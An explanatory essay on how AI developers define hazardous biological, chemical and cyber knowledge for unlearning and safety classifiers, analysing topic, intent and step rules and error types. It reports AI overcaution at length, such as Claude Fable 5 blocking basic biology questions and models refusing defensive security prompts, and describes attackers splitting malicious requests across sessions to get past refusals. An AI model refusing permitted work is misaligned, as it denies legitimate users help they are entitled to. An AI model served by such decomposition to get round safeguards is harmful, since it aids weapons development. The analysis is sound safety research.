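# Defining hazardous knowledge by topic, by intent and by procedural step

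## What a removal scope is and how its errors are counted

A removal scope is a rule that specifies which knowledge an AI model should lack or which answers it should not give. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write these rules mainly for biology, chemistry and computer security, because a capable model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. They need the rule before they can delete "hazardous knowledge" from a model or block questions about it, because the phrase does not by itself determine whether a given document or question is in scope.

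Most of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives two examples. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that crash blood pressure in humans.

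Naming a subject does not specify exactly what to remove. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that synthetic biology and chemistry are too broad and too loosely specified to be targets for deletion. They point out that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, but that a developer who deleted the whole curriculum for that reason would very probably delete too much. Tan and Gong (2025) describe a similar problem in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*. A request for a model that no longer knows a certain public figure leaves open whether to remove the figure's actions and works too, so the engineer has to decide.

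### Four ways to act on a scope

Data filtering means leaving selected text out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a pipeline of rule-based filters and machine-learning classifiers to flag documents containing proxy knowledge about biological threats, removed those documents before training, and then tested whether the resulting model durably lacked the knowledge. Developers of models that work on genetic sequences do something similar. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of one such model, Evo 2, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans.

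Unlearning starts later, with a finished model. The developer changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that the model no longer has the selected knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that performance on everything unrelated must stay the same. In the standard notation, given by Tan and Gong, the training data D is divided into two non-overlapping sets, a forget set D_f and a retention set D_r. The ideal result is the model that training on D_r alone would have produced. The definition problem is deciding which data belongs in each set, and the notation does not provide a rule for this.

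A safety classifier is a separate automated check that reads requests or answers and blocks some of them, but leaves the model's knowledge in place. Anthropic trains its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, on examples derived from a written set of rules. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that they check memory, files and web search results as well as the user's latest message, so a person can trigger one with text they never typed.

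With fallback, the system sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, the user gets an answer from the weaker Opus 5.

### Three rules with three different inputs

A developer can draw the line around a subject, around the purpose of a request or around particular steps of a procedure. It is tempting to treat these as a coarse, a medium and a fine version of one rule. They are functions of different things. Suppose an asker u, in the course of a conversation c, sends a request about a subject s, and the model would reply with the answer a. Let the value 1 mean "withhold" and 0 mean "allow". Then:

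- **Topic-level definition:** Topic(s) = 1 if the subject s is on a list of hazardous subjects.
- **Intent-level definition:** Intent(u, c) = 1 if the asker and the conversation point to a harmful purpose.
- **Step-level definition:** Step(a) = 1 if the answer a supplies at least one procedural step on a list of hazardous steps.

Topic(s) does not depend on the asker or the answer, so a school pupil and a weapons maker get the same verdict, as do a one-line reply and a full protocol. Step(a) does not depend on the asker either, but it does separate the one-line reply from the protocol. Applying Step(a) therefore requires the answer, or a good forecast of it.

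Intent(u, c) can change while the information stays the same. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows this with o3, an OpenAI model whose safety training taught it to comply or refuse based on the prompt's apparent intent. Given the same technical question in two wordings, o3 fully answered the first and refused the second, which was slightly more suggestive of harm. Yuan and colleagues also write that policy writers who cannot rely on intent may fall back on a blanket rule such as "never answer virology requests", which is a topic-level definition, or else risk letting dangerous detail through.

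So the three definitions can return three different verdicts on one request with nobody having misapplied anything.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a legitimate question that a safeguard blocks, or legitimate knowledge that a developer removes. A false negative is a harmful request that the model answers, or hazardous knowledge that stays in place. Identifying either error requires knowing which questions are legitimate by some standard other than the rule being tested.

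In a hypothetical example, a thousand people each ask a model one biology question, and ten of the answers would really help an attacker. The removal scope is "virology", which covers 200 of the questions, including those ten. A perfect classifier for this scope blocks those 200 and no others. It makes no errors as measured against the scope, but it blocks 190 questions whose answers would not have really helped an attacker.

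Those 190 blocks are definition errors, mistakes that the rule makes even when the classifier applies it perfectly. A detection error is a mistake in applying the rule, as when the classifier flags a question about botany. Let H(x) = 1 if request x is hazardous by some outside standard, and let R(x) be the rule's verdict and C(x) the classifier's. A definition error occurs when R(x) differs from H(x), and a detection error occurs when C(x) differs from R(x). Users are affected only when C(x) differs from H(x). Since every value is 0 or 1, the outcome is wrong when exactly one of the two errors occurs. When both occur on the same request, they cancel out. For example, if the rule covers a harmless virology question but the classifier misses it, the question is correctly allowed. A developer who improves the classifier under a bad rule may therefore end up with more false positives.

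The two errors have different remedies (better classifier training for one, a rewritten rule for the other), so it matters that published figures tend to combine them. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 defines a false positive as a classifier firing on out-of-scope content, which is a detection error. But the post also applies the term to blocks that Anthropic intended. It uses it for the biology questions that Fable 5 turned away at launch, when the company was blocking nearly all of biology, and for requests in the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier is set to block.

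Anthropic then reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. It rewrote the classifier's rules to exclude benign uses and retrained the classifier on them, so the figure combines the effect of a changed definition with any improvement in detection, and the two cannot be separated from the percentage alone. The cybersecurity figure has the same problem. Anthropic credits the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the next version, with 60% fewer false positives, and says this is partly because users may now search software for vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Neither percentage measures false negatives. On those, Anthropic says only that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, which again checks the classifier against its own scope.

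OpenAI's experiments have a similar limit. Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, generated four answers to each, and had a model grade every answer as safe or unsafe according to whether it violated the content policy for its category. This is a sensible test of whether a model follows the policy, but it doesn't measure whether the policy draws the line in the right place.

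### Uplift as the outside standard

H(x) must therefore be defined independently of the rule. The standard for comparing the three definitions is uplift, meaning how much an answer would add to what someone who means harm could do without the model. When counting errors, a question is legitimate if its answer would add little.

Developers already reason in roughly these terms. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour now asks whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, and that procedural guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and ideation all count towards this. Anthropic defines significant uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere else. The two tests can give different results. A model that explains a published recipe lowers the barrier even though every fact in the explanation is available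 elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues raise this case, as well as that of a user who lacks a single piece, harmless in itself, and gets it from the model. The broader test is better, because what people can do without the model depends on what they can understand as well as what they can look up.

This makes the standard less precise than a list. Uplift varies with the person, because an answer that is trivial to an expert may get a novice past the hardest part. Anyone applying the standard has to choose a reference attacker and then rely on estimates from experts in the field, who will sometimes disagree.

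*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models handle biological research prompts, has a tidier standard for which prompts models should refuse. Such a prompt must meet several conditions. It must concern material that is already high-risk by published criteria, such as official control lists or the laboratory containment level it requires. It must have no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic framing. And it must be specific enough that a knowledgeable evaluator would independently agree that refusal is right. This standard doesn't depend on any developer's own rule, but its first condition is effectively a list of subjects, so using it to evaluate topic-level definitions would mean judging them partly by another topic rule.

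Under the uplift standard, blocking an honest specialist's question counts as correct if the answer would greatly help an attacker and the developer cannot tell the two apart. This looks harsh because the specialist gets no answer, but the developer could not answer the specialist without also answering the attacker. Once the developer has verified who the specialist is and what they work on, it can answer them without also answering an attacker, so the same block counts as a false positive.

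### One request at a time, or every asker at once

Errors also differ in how widely they apply. A classifier makes errors on individual requests. It may block one clinician but not another who phrased the same question differently, and the blocked clinician may still get a usable answer from the fallback model. An error can also affect the rest of that conversation, but not other conversations. Anthropic notes that after a switch the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes back, and that the original message may trigger the check again if it is still there. The developer can also revise the classifier while the model is in use. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules over several weeks.

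Removal from the weights happens before anyone asks a question, so it cannot vary by user. If the forget set is too broad, the student, the clinician and the attacker all lose the same knowledge, and rewording the question will not bring it back. If it is too narrow, the hazardous knowledge left in the model is available to all of them. Barez and colleagues warn of a further kind of false negative, in which a model rebuilds a deleted capability by recombining the harmless knowledge it kept. A developer can make removal less all-or-nothing by keeping more than one model, although the removal scope is still the same for everyone using a given model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions a technique that produces one version with the dual-use capability, for trusted users, and one without it, and describes this as an advantage over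 data filtering.

### Ten test questions

Definitions are easy to admire in the abstract, so each of the three has to face the same ten questions, all of a sort that people ask in the ordinary course of study or work:

1. A student asks what mitochondria do.
2. A clinician asks how to read a patient's test result for orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox.
3. A bioinformatician asks how to align influenza genomes, that is, how to line up their sequences for comparison.
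4. A vaccine developer asks why an attenuated (weakened) virus is growing poorly.
5. A toxicologist asks how organophosphates, a class of chemicals that includes both insecticides and nerve agents, act on the body, and how doctors treat the poisoning.
6. A process chemist asks what could replace a hazardous reagent.
7. A historian asks about the Soviet biological weapons programme.
8. An incident responder, whose job is to deal with computer break-ins, asks what a captured malware sample does.
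9. An administrator asks whether a published software flaw affects their own server.
10. A virologist asks for help with a grant proposal about mutations and transmissibility.

The tenth closely resembles a reported case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes one of the cases, in which a researcher wanted Claude's help in writing an application for funding. The planned work was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, and the pathogen was chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread. An honest virologist could write much the same proposal, and Anthropic commented that sophisticated actors use the dual-use nature of biology to keep up a kind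 of "plausible deniability".

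## Defining hazard by subject matter

The rule Topic(s) assumes that a request has a single subject s, but few real questions have only one. A bioinformatician who wants to align influenza genomes has a question about software, genetics, virology and one particular virus. To cover such cases, let L be the list of hazardous subjects and S(x) the set of subjects that request x touches. A topic-level definition then withholds an answer whenever S(x) and L share a member. A rule based only on the main subject might classify the bioinformatician's request as a software question and allow it, while a rule based on every subject would block it if virology is on the list. "We block virology" is therefore incomplete as a definition, because it doesn't specify which of these two rules applies.

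### Discipline, subfield or list of names

The entries on L can be whole disciplines such as biology, subfields such as virology or exploit development, or named agents and techniques such as the smallpox virus or a particular way of modifying viruses. A list that contains another blocks everything the narrower list blocks, and usually more, so widening a list can remove false negatives but never false positives.

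Suppose again that ten of a thousand biology questions have answers that would really help an attacker. All ten are among the 200 questions on virology. Suppose also that a list of named viruses covers 30 questions, including six of the ten.

| Scope | Questions blocked | Hazardous questions caught | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named viruses | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Virology | 200 | 10 | 190 |
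| Biology | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |

Widening the rule from the named viruses to all of virology catches four more hazardous questions and blocks 166 more harmless ones, about 42 for each extra catch. Widening it again to all of biology blocks another 800 harmless questions and catches nothing new. A broad rule is appealing mostly because a developer doesn't know in advance which topics the ten hazardous questions will concern. If two of them concerned toxins instead of viruses, only the biology rule would catch them.

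A list of names can cover both too much and too little. One that includes smallpox may cover the clinician's question about an orthopoxvirus test, even though the answer helps a patient and not an attacker. It does not cover a question about making an unlisted virus spread more easily. The developer can close that gap by adding techniques to the list, but vaccine researchers use many of the same techniques.

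### The WMDP benchmark and its three hazard levels

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest published attempt to define hazardous knowledge by topic. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the benchmark is a standard test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. A summary page from the Center for AI Safety, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives an earlier count of 4,157, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

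Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. Green is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do or the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. Yellow includes expert-level virology, reverse genetics (methods for reconstructing viruses) and, in computing, reverse engineering and other precursors to vulnerability research. Red is the knowledge of how to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Every question in WMDP is yellow. They plan to eliminate red knowledge by removing yellow knowledge, while keeping as much green knowledge as possible.

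This is an indirect way to remove red knowledge, and Li and colleagues chose it because a public dataset of red questions would itself help attackers. They wrote questions about knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of red knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Outside lawyers helped to assess the set against US export controls.

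The reasoning differs for precursors, components and neighbours, and is stronger for some than for others. Li and colleagues treat research on making dangerous pathogens more transmissible or virulent as a precursor to developing novel viruses, so a model that lacks knowledge of this research should also lack much of the knowledge needed to develop such viruses. A cyberweapon needs several components, and a model that lacks knowledge of one cannot supply the whole weapon. The question writers could therefore focus on components with mainly offensive uses and leave out the dual-use ones.

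Defining hazard by topic is weakest when a topic mixes harmless questions with very hazardous ones, as some in chemistry do. For these topics, Li and colleagues wrote questions near the boundary between the two as proxies for the more hazardous ones. A model could lack the knowledge these proxies test and still have the more hazardous knowledge. The approach therefore works only if removing one piece of knowledge also removes similar knowledge, and a method that does this will probably remove harmless knowledge too. There is some evidence of both effects. The Center for AI Safety reports that unlearning the public material also removed knowledge tested by more hazardous questions that it had kept private, while Li and colleagues found that their method sharply lowered scores in introductory virology and computer security.

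Li and colleagues chose the subjects using threat models, which describe how an attack would proceed. For biology, the stages are choosing a threat, designing it, building it, testing it and releasing it. They picked subjects that bear on those stages, including the history of biological weapons, viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) and reverse genetics. The developer still removes knowledge by subject rather than by stage. The biology forget set is a collection of research papers on those subjects, and the papers contain much besides the dangerous parts.

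Compiling such a list takes a lot of judgement, as some entries show. Li and colleagues acknowledge that viral vectors have significant benefits in gene therapy, but they doubt that wide public access to information about them has much value. A gene therapy researcher would probably disagree. They also concede that a low-skilled person can readily find most of their material on the building stage online. Removing that material achieves almost nothing under Anthropic's narrow test of uplift, though it does achieve something under OpenAI's broader test.

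For chemistry, Li and colleagues wrote the questions but did not try to make the model unlearn the knowledge, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to its general abilities. This is a sensible use of a topic list, which can help measure a model's knowledge even when it is too imprecise to determine what the model should unlearn.

### The argument for topic rules, premise by premise

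The argument for defining hazard by subject matter has four premises: dangerous details cluster by subject, subjects are easy to recognise, applying the rule requires no guesses about motives, and stating it does not require publishing a list of dangerous steps. Each premise is partly true, but an objection to each limits how strongly it supports the rule.

Dangerous details clearly cluster by subject. Someone building a biological weapon needs biology, and a model that knew none would be of little use to them. But legitimate work clusters in the same subjects, and there is far more of it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* is an example, and an awkward one for the company. It presents protein design and analytical chemistry tasks as representative of early drug development and reports results from Mythos and Opus models, but notes that Anthropic's most capable model currently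 blocks life science research tasks. Some dangerous steps also fall outside the obvious subject. The WMDP threat model for chemical weapons includes buying materials and transporting the product undetected, neither of which is chemistry, so a topic rule that covered these steps would have to extend to subjects such as shipping.

Subjects are easier to recognise than purposes, at least when the subjects are far apart. A question about econometrics is clearly not about viruses, whoever asks it. Subjects are harder to tell apart at their borders, which is where a topic rule matters most. How doctors treat organophosphate poisoning is a question in both medicine and toxicology, and whether a toxicologist gets an answer depends on which label the question gets. An attacker can also describe a problem without naming the subject, so the classifier has to infer it from the technical content.

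The premise about motives is the strongest of the four. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers pass dangerous tasks off as ordinary research, and under a topic rule they gain nothing by doing so. But the rule also ignores good evidence about who is asking. A hospital laboratory whose staff the developer has already checked gets the same refusal as an anonymous account, unless the developer adds a separate rule for verified access.

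The last premise is weaker than it seems. A single word such as "virology" gives an attacker no help, whereas a detailed list of the most important steps could serve as a guide. That is a reason to keep the detailed list private, as the Center for AI Safety did with its most hazardous questions, rather than to do without one. Outsiders cannot check a private list for mistakes, but a one-word public scope gives them little to check either. A topic rule also becomes less safe to publish as it gets narrower, because a precise list of named techniques reveals some of what a list of steps would.

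Together, the premises make a fair case for topic rules as a first barrier when a developer knows little about which topics are hazardous. They do not show that any particular subject is narrow enough to block without also blocking too much harmless material.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic publicly tried a very broad topic rule when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable 5 kept the existing classifiers, which targeted harmful chemical and biological uses, and added new ones that target subjects, triggering on "topics related to" biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and other areas.

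Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch because of its risk assessment. It judged that the underlying model could assist with known chemical and biological weapons but did not cross its threshold for novel ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August it explained that a more precise classifier needed further research, and that waiting for it would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The broad block let everyone else use the model in the meantime. The company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

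Simple arithmetic shows what this argument requires. Let p be the probability that a request is hazardous, c_FN the cost of answering a hazardous request and c_FP the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile if

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP.

In the hypothetical example, 10 of the 200 virology questions are hazardous, so p is 5%, and blocking them all is worthwhile if a miss does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless block. This is easy to accept for weapons that could kill many people. It is much harder to apply to a question about mitochondria, because the answer is in school textbooks and adds nothing to what an attacker can do. In that case p is practically zero, so blocking isn't worthwhile even if misuse would be very harmful. The remaining argument for blocking such questions is that Anthropic could not yet reliably separate them from dangerous ones, so it accepted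 many definition errors to avoid the worse kind of detection error.

Users noticed at once. *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes tests by The Verge in which Fable 5 would not describe a cell membrane or explain the causes of hay fever, how asthma drugs work or how antibiotic resistance arises. It sometimes answered "what is cancer" and "what is DNA". The older Opus 4.8, which took over the blocked requests, answered nearly all of them in full. Silicon Canals reported that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, complained that in Anthropic's coding tool the classifier was firing on essentially the first turn of new sessions.

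Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the checks on Fable 5 also read files and memory. This may explain such early blocks. Reading a researcher's project files adds every subject in them to S(x), so under an any-subject rule, a request to tidy up some code can count as biology.

The overall figures from the launch look much milder, but they are compatible with blocking every biologist. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected. If 3% of sessions concerned biology, a rule that blocked all of them would leave 97% unaffected.

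### A test with 120 academic questions

The most detailed outside numbers come from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, self-published test from June 2026. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of academic multiple-choice questions, and each prompt asked for only the letter of the answer. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards and not from the test software.

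| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how infrared spectroscopy helps identify organic molecules. Each answer was a single letter, so none could have given an attacker meaningful help.

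The test covers one configuration at one point in time, as its write-up notes, and Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. The samples are also small. The write-up emphasizes that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but if the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten. The safer finding is that Fable 5 blocked most of the questions in the life sciences and chemistry but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

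The biology blocks were definition errors, although the write-up calls the pattern a misfire. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all of biology, so the classifier was applying the rule correctly when it stopped all 15 school questions. The blocks in virology and medicine were also definition errors, as were those in chemistry if the scope was what the system card describes. The detection errors were among the questions that got through. Fable 5 answered four virology questions that a strict reading of the launch rule would have blocked. Those questions were harmless, so the detection errors cancelled out the definition errors and the user got the right result.

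Computer security is harder to classify because Anthropic has described the rule in two ways. The system card refers to classifiers for topics related to cybersecurity, and by that wording the classifier missed all 15 questions. The help page describes a narrower scope of offensive techniques, such as building exploits, malware or attack tools. Academic questions fall outside that scope, so by that wording the classifier made no errors. A detection error rate is meaningless until the developer settles on one statement of the rule.

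### The narrower rule of August 2026

Anthropic disabled the model for part of June because of a US export control order, and the biology rule was still broad when the model came back. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints from early July, including one from the physician Derya Unutmaz after Fable 5 blocked a request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. A notice to users described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now".

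In early August, Anthropic narrowed the rule from a discipline to a set of subfields, with exceptions for everyday use. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare professionals with more clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and the help page also lists drug design as blocked. Anthropic says the model still can't be used for professional biology research or drug development. The change reached Anthropic's own services first, and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. For a time, the same question could therefore be treated differently depending on where the user asked it.

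In Anthropic's own testing, the new classifier produced about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks than the launch rule did. If it catches as much of the newly defined scope as the old classifier did, roughly 85% of the earlier fallbacks in that testing were on requests that Anthropic later decided to allow, which makes them definition errors in the launch rule by the company's revised standard.

Refusing the same question can now be a different kind of error. If Fable 5 refuses a school question about natural selection today, the classifier has made a detection error, unless the question falls in the safety margin that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Refusing to explain to a vaccine developer why a weakened virus grows poorly follows the rule as written. Whether that is a definition error depends on how much the answer would help an attacker, and nobody has published an estimate of how many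 virology questions would help enough to justify blocking them. The exceptions also overlap with the subjects that stayed blocked. The clinician's question about an orthopoxvirus test concerns both a lab result and virology, and the published description doesn't specify whether the exception or the block takes precedence.

There is no comparable figure for harmful requests that the rule misses. The self-published test included no harmful requests, so it cannot show whether the launch rule caught the dangerous questions it was meant to catch. The system card's executive summary describes the cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult to break, but it makes no such claim for biology. On the help page, Anthropic says that biology is among the categories with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no number. It cites these low rates as a reason for charging API customers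 and others for some blocked requests. The public evidence therefore shows that the narrower rule inconveniences far fewer people, but not whether or how much the change reduced safety.

### Whether biology is the right subject to block

Some critics object to the whole approach. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from June 2026, an anonymous biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so being dual-use cannot justify special restrictions. In the biologist's view, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to show with data that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. The biologist finds no such evidence for current models and warns that rules like Fable 5's would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework if they were applied to every new model.

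The demand for evidence is reasonable, and the coursework complaint was right, as Anthropic in effect conceded when it narrowed the rule. The biologist's larger claim is that progress in biology depends on slow experiments with living systems, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not find the best drug among some 10^60 possible molecules by reasoning alone. If the same is true of weapons, a model's answers add little, fewer questions are hazardous, and more of the blocks in virology are definition errors.

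But the comparison with drug discovery fits only some weapons. Someone who wants a new pathogen with particular properties does face a similar search, and would need experiments to test each design. Someone trying to reproduce a known pathogen mainly needs to get established methods to work, and help with troubleshooting could save them a good deal of time. Anthropic's June assessment put the model's clearest risk in this second category. The bottleneck argument is therefore a better objection to blocking protein and drug design than to blocking the parts of virology that deal with known pathogens.

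## Defining hazard by the purpose of the request

A virologist writing a vaccine grant and a virologist working for a weapons programme can send a model the same paragraph about chikungunya. A rule based on topic treats both requests the same way, while a rule based on intent is meant to help the first virologist and refuse the second, as most people would expect a knowledgeable human to do. But "purpose" can mean what the asker states, what the system infers or what the asker really wants, and the three often differ.

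### Stated, inferred and real purpose

The stated purpose is the reason the asker gives for wanting the answer, such as "I'm a nurse" or "this is for a novel". The inferred purpose is the conclusion a model, a classifier or an investigator draws from the evidence, which includes the stated purpose, the wording of the request, the rest of the conversation, any uploaded files and perhaps the history of the account. The real purpose is what the asker means to do with the answer.

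Only the real purpose makes the request wrongful, and no system observes it. What a developer can build is a rule about inferred purpose. Let h = 1 if the asker's real purpose is harmful, and let e be the evidence that the asker u and the conversation c provide. The system estimates the probability q = P(h = 1 | e), and the rule is

Intent(u, c) = 1 if q > t.

The threshold t depends on how much harm each of the two errors does. Rearranging the earlier inequality for when blocking is worthwhile gives t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

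As with Anthropic's cybersecurity rule, the wording of the rule affects how an error is classified. Blocking an honest person is a detection error if the rule is "we block people who mean harm", but it may be a definition error if the rule is "we block conversations that suggest harm". Outsiders can use a transcript to check only whether the second rule was followed.

Even with perfect knowledge of purpose, a pure intent rule would make definition errors, because an attacker may also ask a harmless question, such as what mitochondria do. Answering that question does almost no harm, so c_FN is close to zero and the threshold t is close to 1. The right threshold therefore depends on the content of the answer, which the rule doesn't consider.

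Honest people can also serve a harmful project. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work, so even an accurate test of intent would have cleared them.

### Purpose tests in treaties and criminal law

Lawyers have defined weapons by purpose for decades. The first article of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention bans no microbe by name. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection,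 and the types and quantities fit that purpose. It also lists chemicals, but the lists determine what states must declare and what inspectors check, so an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if its owner intends to use it as one.

Both treaties tie purpose to quantity. A laboratory that needs a few milligrams of a toxin for research would have trouble justifying having a few kilograms. The same check can't be applied to a question put to a chatbot, because a question has no quantity.

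A US criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), comes closer to the problem because it covers information. It applies to teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and to distributing information about how to do so. These acts are crimes only if the person intends the information to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it that way. A chemistry teacher who suspects nothing commits no offence under it, even if the lesson turns out to be dangerous.

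The second situation resembles a model's, but the statute requires knowledge, and a safety rule with the same requirement would block almost nothing. A developer can reasonably act on a much lower q than a court can, because a wrong conviction can put someone in prison for years, while a wrong refusal usually just leaves someone without an answer.

Courts and inspectors have far more evidence than a model does. A prosecutor can show a jury seized computers, purchase records and messages to accomplices, and can question a defendant who testifies. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit sites, compare stocks with declarations and take samples. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, which is one reason states have found it hard to settle accusations under it. A model has only some text and a few seconds to assess it, and can rarely check any claim in the text.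 Its developer can see more, including payment details, network addresses and other sessions, but can't inspect the user's laboratory.

Asking a follow-up question would help somewhat. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience refusals from chatbots when seeking mental health support, professionals contrasted the models with clinicians, who ask about the need behind a request. One said she would ask a patient who wanted methamphetamine what they were seeking from it, and that the answer might involve the rent. Both users and professionals wanted models to ask clarifying questions before refusing. This approach suits people who want help and have no reason to lie, but an attacker can prepare a false answer.

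### The argument from traces

The argument for an intent-level rule begins with dual use. The same fact can help both a doctor and an attacker, so the fact alone cannot distinguish them. They differ in purpose, so the rule should rely on the evidence of purpose in what people write and do.

The opening premise is true of much of biology but not of everything. Li and colleagues found components of cyberweapons that have mainly offensive uses, and a developer can define the hazard of those largely by content. Whether a user is safe also depends on skill and care as well as purpose. Anthropic points out that research on adapting avian influenza to mammals creates opportunities for serious laboratory accidents, which can happen even when the researchers mean well.

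Evidence of a requester's purpose often lies outside the conversation being judged. In one case from Anthropic's misuse report, a Russia-based procurement manager sought German-made magnetometers, supposedly for civilian biomedical work. The emails to suppliers disguised the end user, but briefings that the manager wrote with Claude for a director openly described the scheme as a way round European trade controls. Anyone who read both sets of documents could see the purpose, yet Anthropic says that each request looked mundane by itself. A Yemen-based group that used Claude to write missile guidance software split its work across sessions so that no single one revealed the aim. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor, who had more success after breaking the work into smaller pieces.

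Monitoring whole accounts can recover some of these traces. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. Because the study covered only banned accounts, it doesn't show how often honest security teams orchestrate their work the same way.

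Evidence of intent in a request is useful only if it is more common among people who mean harm than among people who don't. Stated purposes are poor evidence by this standard. Stating a purpose takes little effort, so an attacker can copy whatever an honest person would say. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Honest professionals also rarely state a purpose, because the question is routine to them.

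A hypothetical calculation shows the effect. Suppose that one asker in 1,000 means harm, that half of the harmful askers claim to have authorisation, and that 6% of the honest ones do. Among those who make the claim, the share who mean harm is

q = (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.06) ≈ 0.8%.

Harm is about eight times as likely when someone makes the claim, so more suspicion is rational. But more than 99% of the people who make it are still honest, and refusing them all is worthwhile only if missing an attacker does about 120 times as much harm as refusing an honest person. If attackers learn that the claim counts against them, they will stop making it, and treating it as suspicious will then mainly penalise honest people.

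### Experiments on naming a profession or an authorisation

Models sometimes refuse to help people who defend computer networks. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which students protect live systems from professional attackers. Every prompt served a legitimate defensive purpose, so every refusal was a false positive. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague or watered-down help as refusal.

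Models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned their authorisation, for example by saying they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of prompts in which they didn't. The two groups of prompts may have differed in other ways, so Campbell and colleagues also rephrased prompts to remove the authorisation, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that mentioning authorisation increases refusals, but they describe rephrasing prompts that the models had refused, and a model that answers inconsistently will accept some of those on a second try anyway.

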